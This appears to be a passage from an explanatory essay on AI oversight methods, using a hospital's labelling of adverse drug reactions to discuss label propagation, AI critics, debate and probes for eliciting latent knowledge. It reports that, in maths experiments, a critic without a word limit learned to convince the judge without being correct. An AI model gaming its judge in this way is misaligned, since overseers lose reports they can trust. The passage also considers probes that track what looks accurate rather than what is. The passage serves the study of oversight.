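The hospital could use propagation, which is quick and good at sorting cases, to decide which notes should go to slower methods that are better at judging them. In the earlier example, the rule missed 100 reactions, 70 of them among the 1,000 notes just below its cut-off. If the specialist spent five hours reading 100 of those notes at random, she would expect to find seven missed reactions. Suppose instead that an AI critic read all 1,000 and picked out 100 for her, including 50 of the 70 missed reactions. She could confirm those 50 in the same five hours,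 and recall would rise from 80% to 90%.

The critic would not help with the 30 missed reactions further from the cut-off, because those notes would never reach it. If those reactions all involved a single new drug, the hospital would need a random audit to find out, and the notes the critic picked can't serve as one.

A hospital could also hold debates only about notes on which the propagation rule and a model applying a rubric disagree, and send the specialist the notes that the judges are still unsure about. The procedure of Candès and colleagues could then set the level of uncertainty at which she has to take over.

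A developer could also use debate to get better seed labels for difficult cases and then propagate them. This is riskier, because if the wrong side wins a single debate, nearest-neighbour assignment could mislabel dozens of notes.

### What if the model's features miss the property?

Any method that reads labels from a model's representations depends on those representations containing the property that matters. In the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the method may have been unable to find that property. It relied on how strongly the model favoured one of two responses, and those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked in the wrong way, because the model had to choose without reasoning first. A probe has a similar limit if it reads activations before the model has worked through the case. A critic that compares dates and test results step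 by step may detect something that the probe can't.

A feature that tracks a slightly different property is harder to detect. Suppose a model represents both whether a discharge summary is accurate and whether it would look accurate to a specialist. On summaries she can judge well, the two nearly always agree, so a probe trained on her labels could follow either one. They differ on summaries with errors she would miss, but more of her labels won't help, because she would label those summaries as accurate. Researchers use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the broader problem of getting a model to report what it represents as true rather than what people would believe.

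Debate and critiques can partly help because a critic can point out an error that the specialist would have missed, and she can then check it. But the training reward is ambiguous in the same way, because a critic earns it by convincing the judge, whether or not the critique is correct. In the maths experiments, the critic without a word limit learned to convince the judge without being right.

The hospital can test for the problem in cases where later evidence reveals the right answer. If a patient took the suspected drug again and the reaction returned, or a biopsy identified another cause, the hospital knows more than the specialist did when she read the original note. It can train a probe on her labels and test it on cases where she turned out to be wrong. If the probe repeats most of her mistakes, it has probably learned her judgment rather than the property. It is more promising if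 the probe gets many of those cases right, but the test covers only the kinds of mistake that later evidence can reveal.
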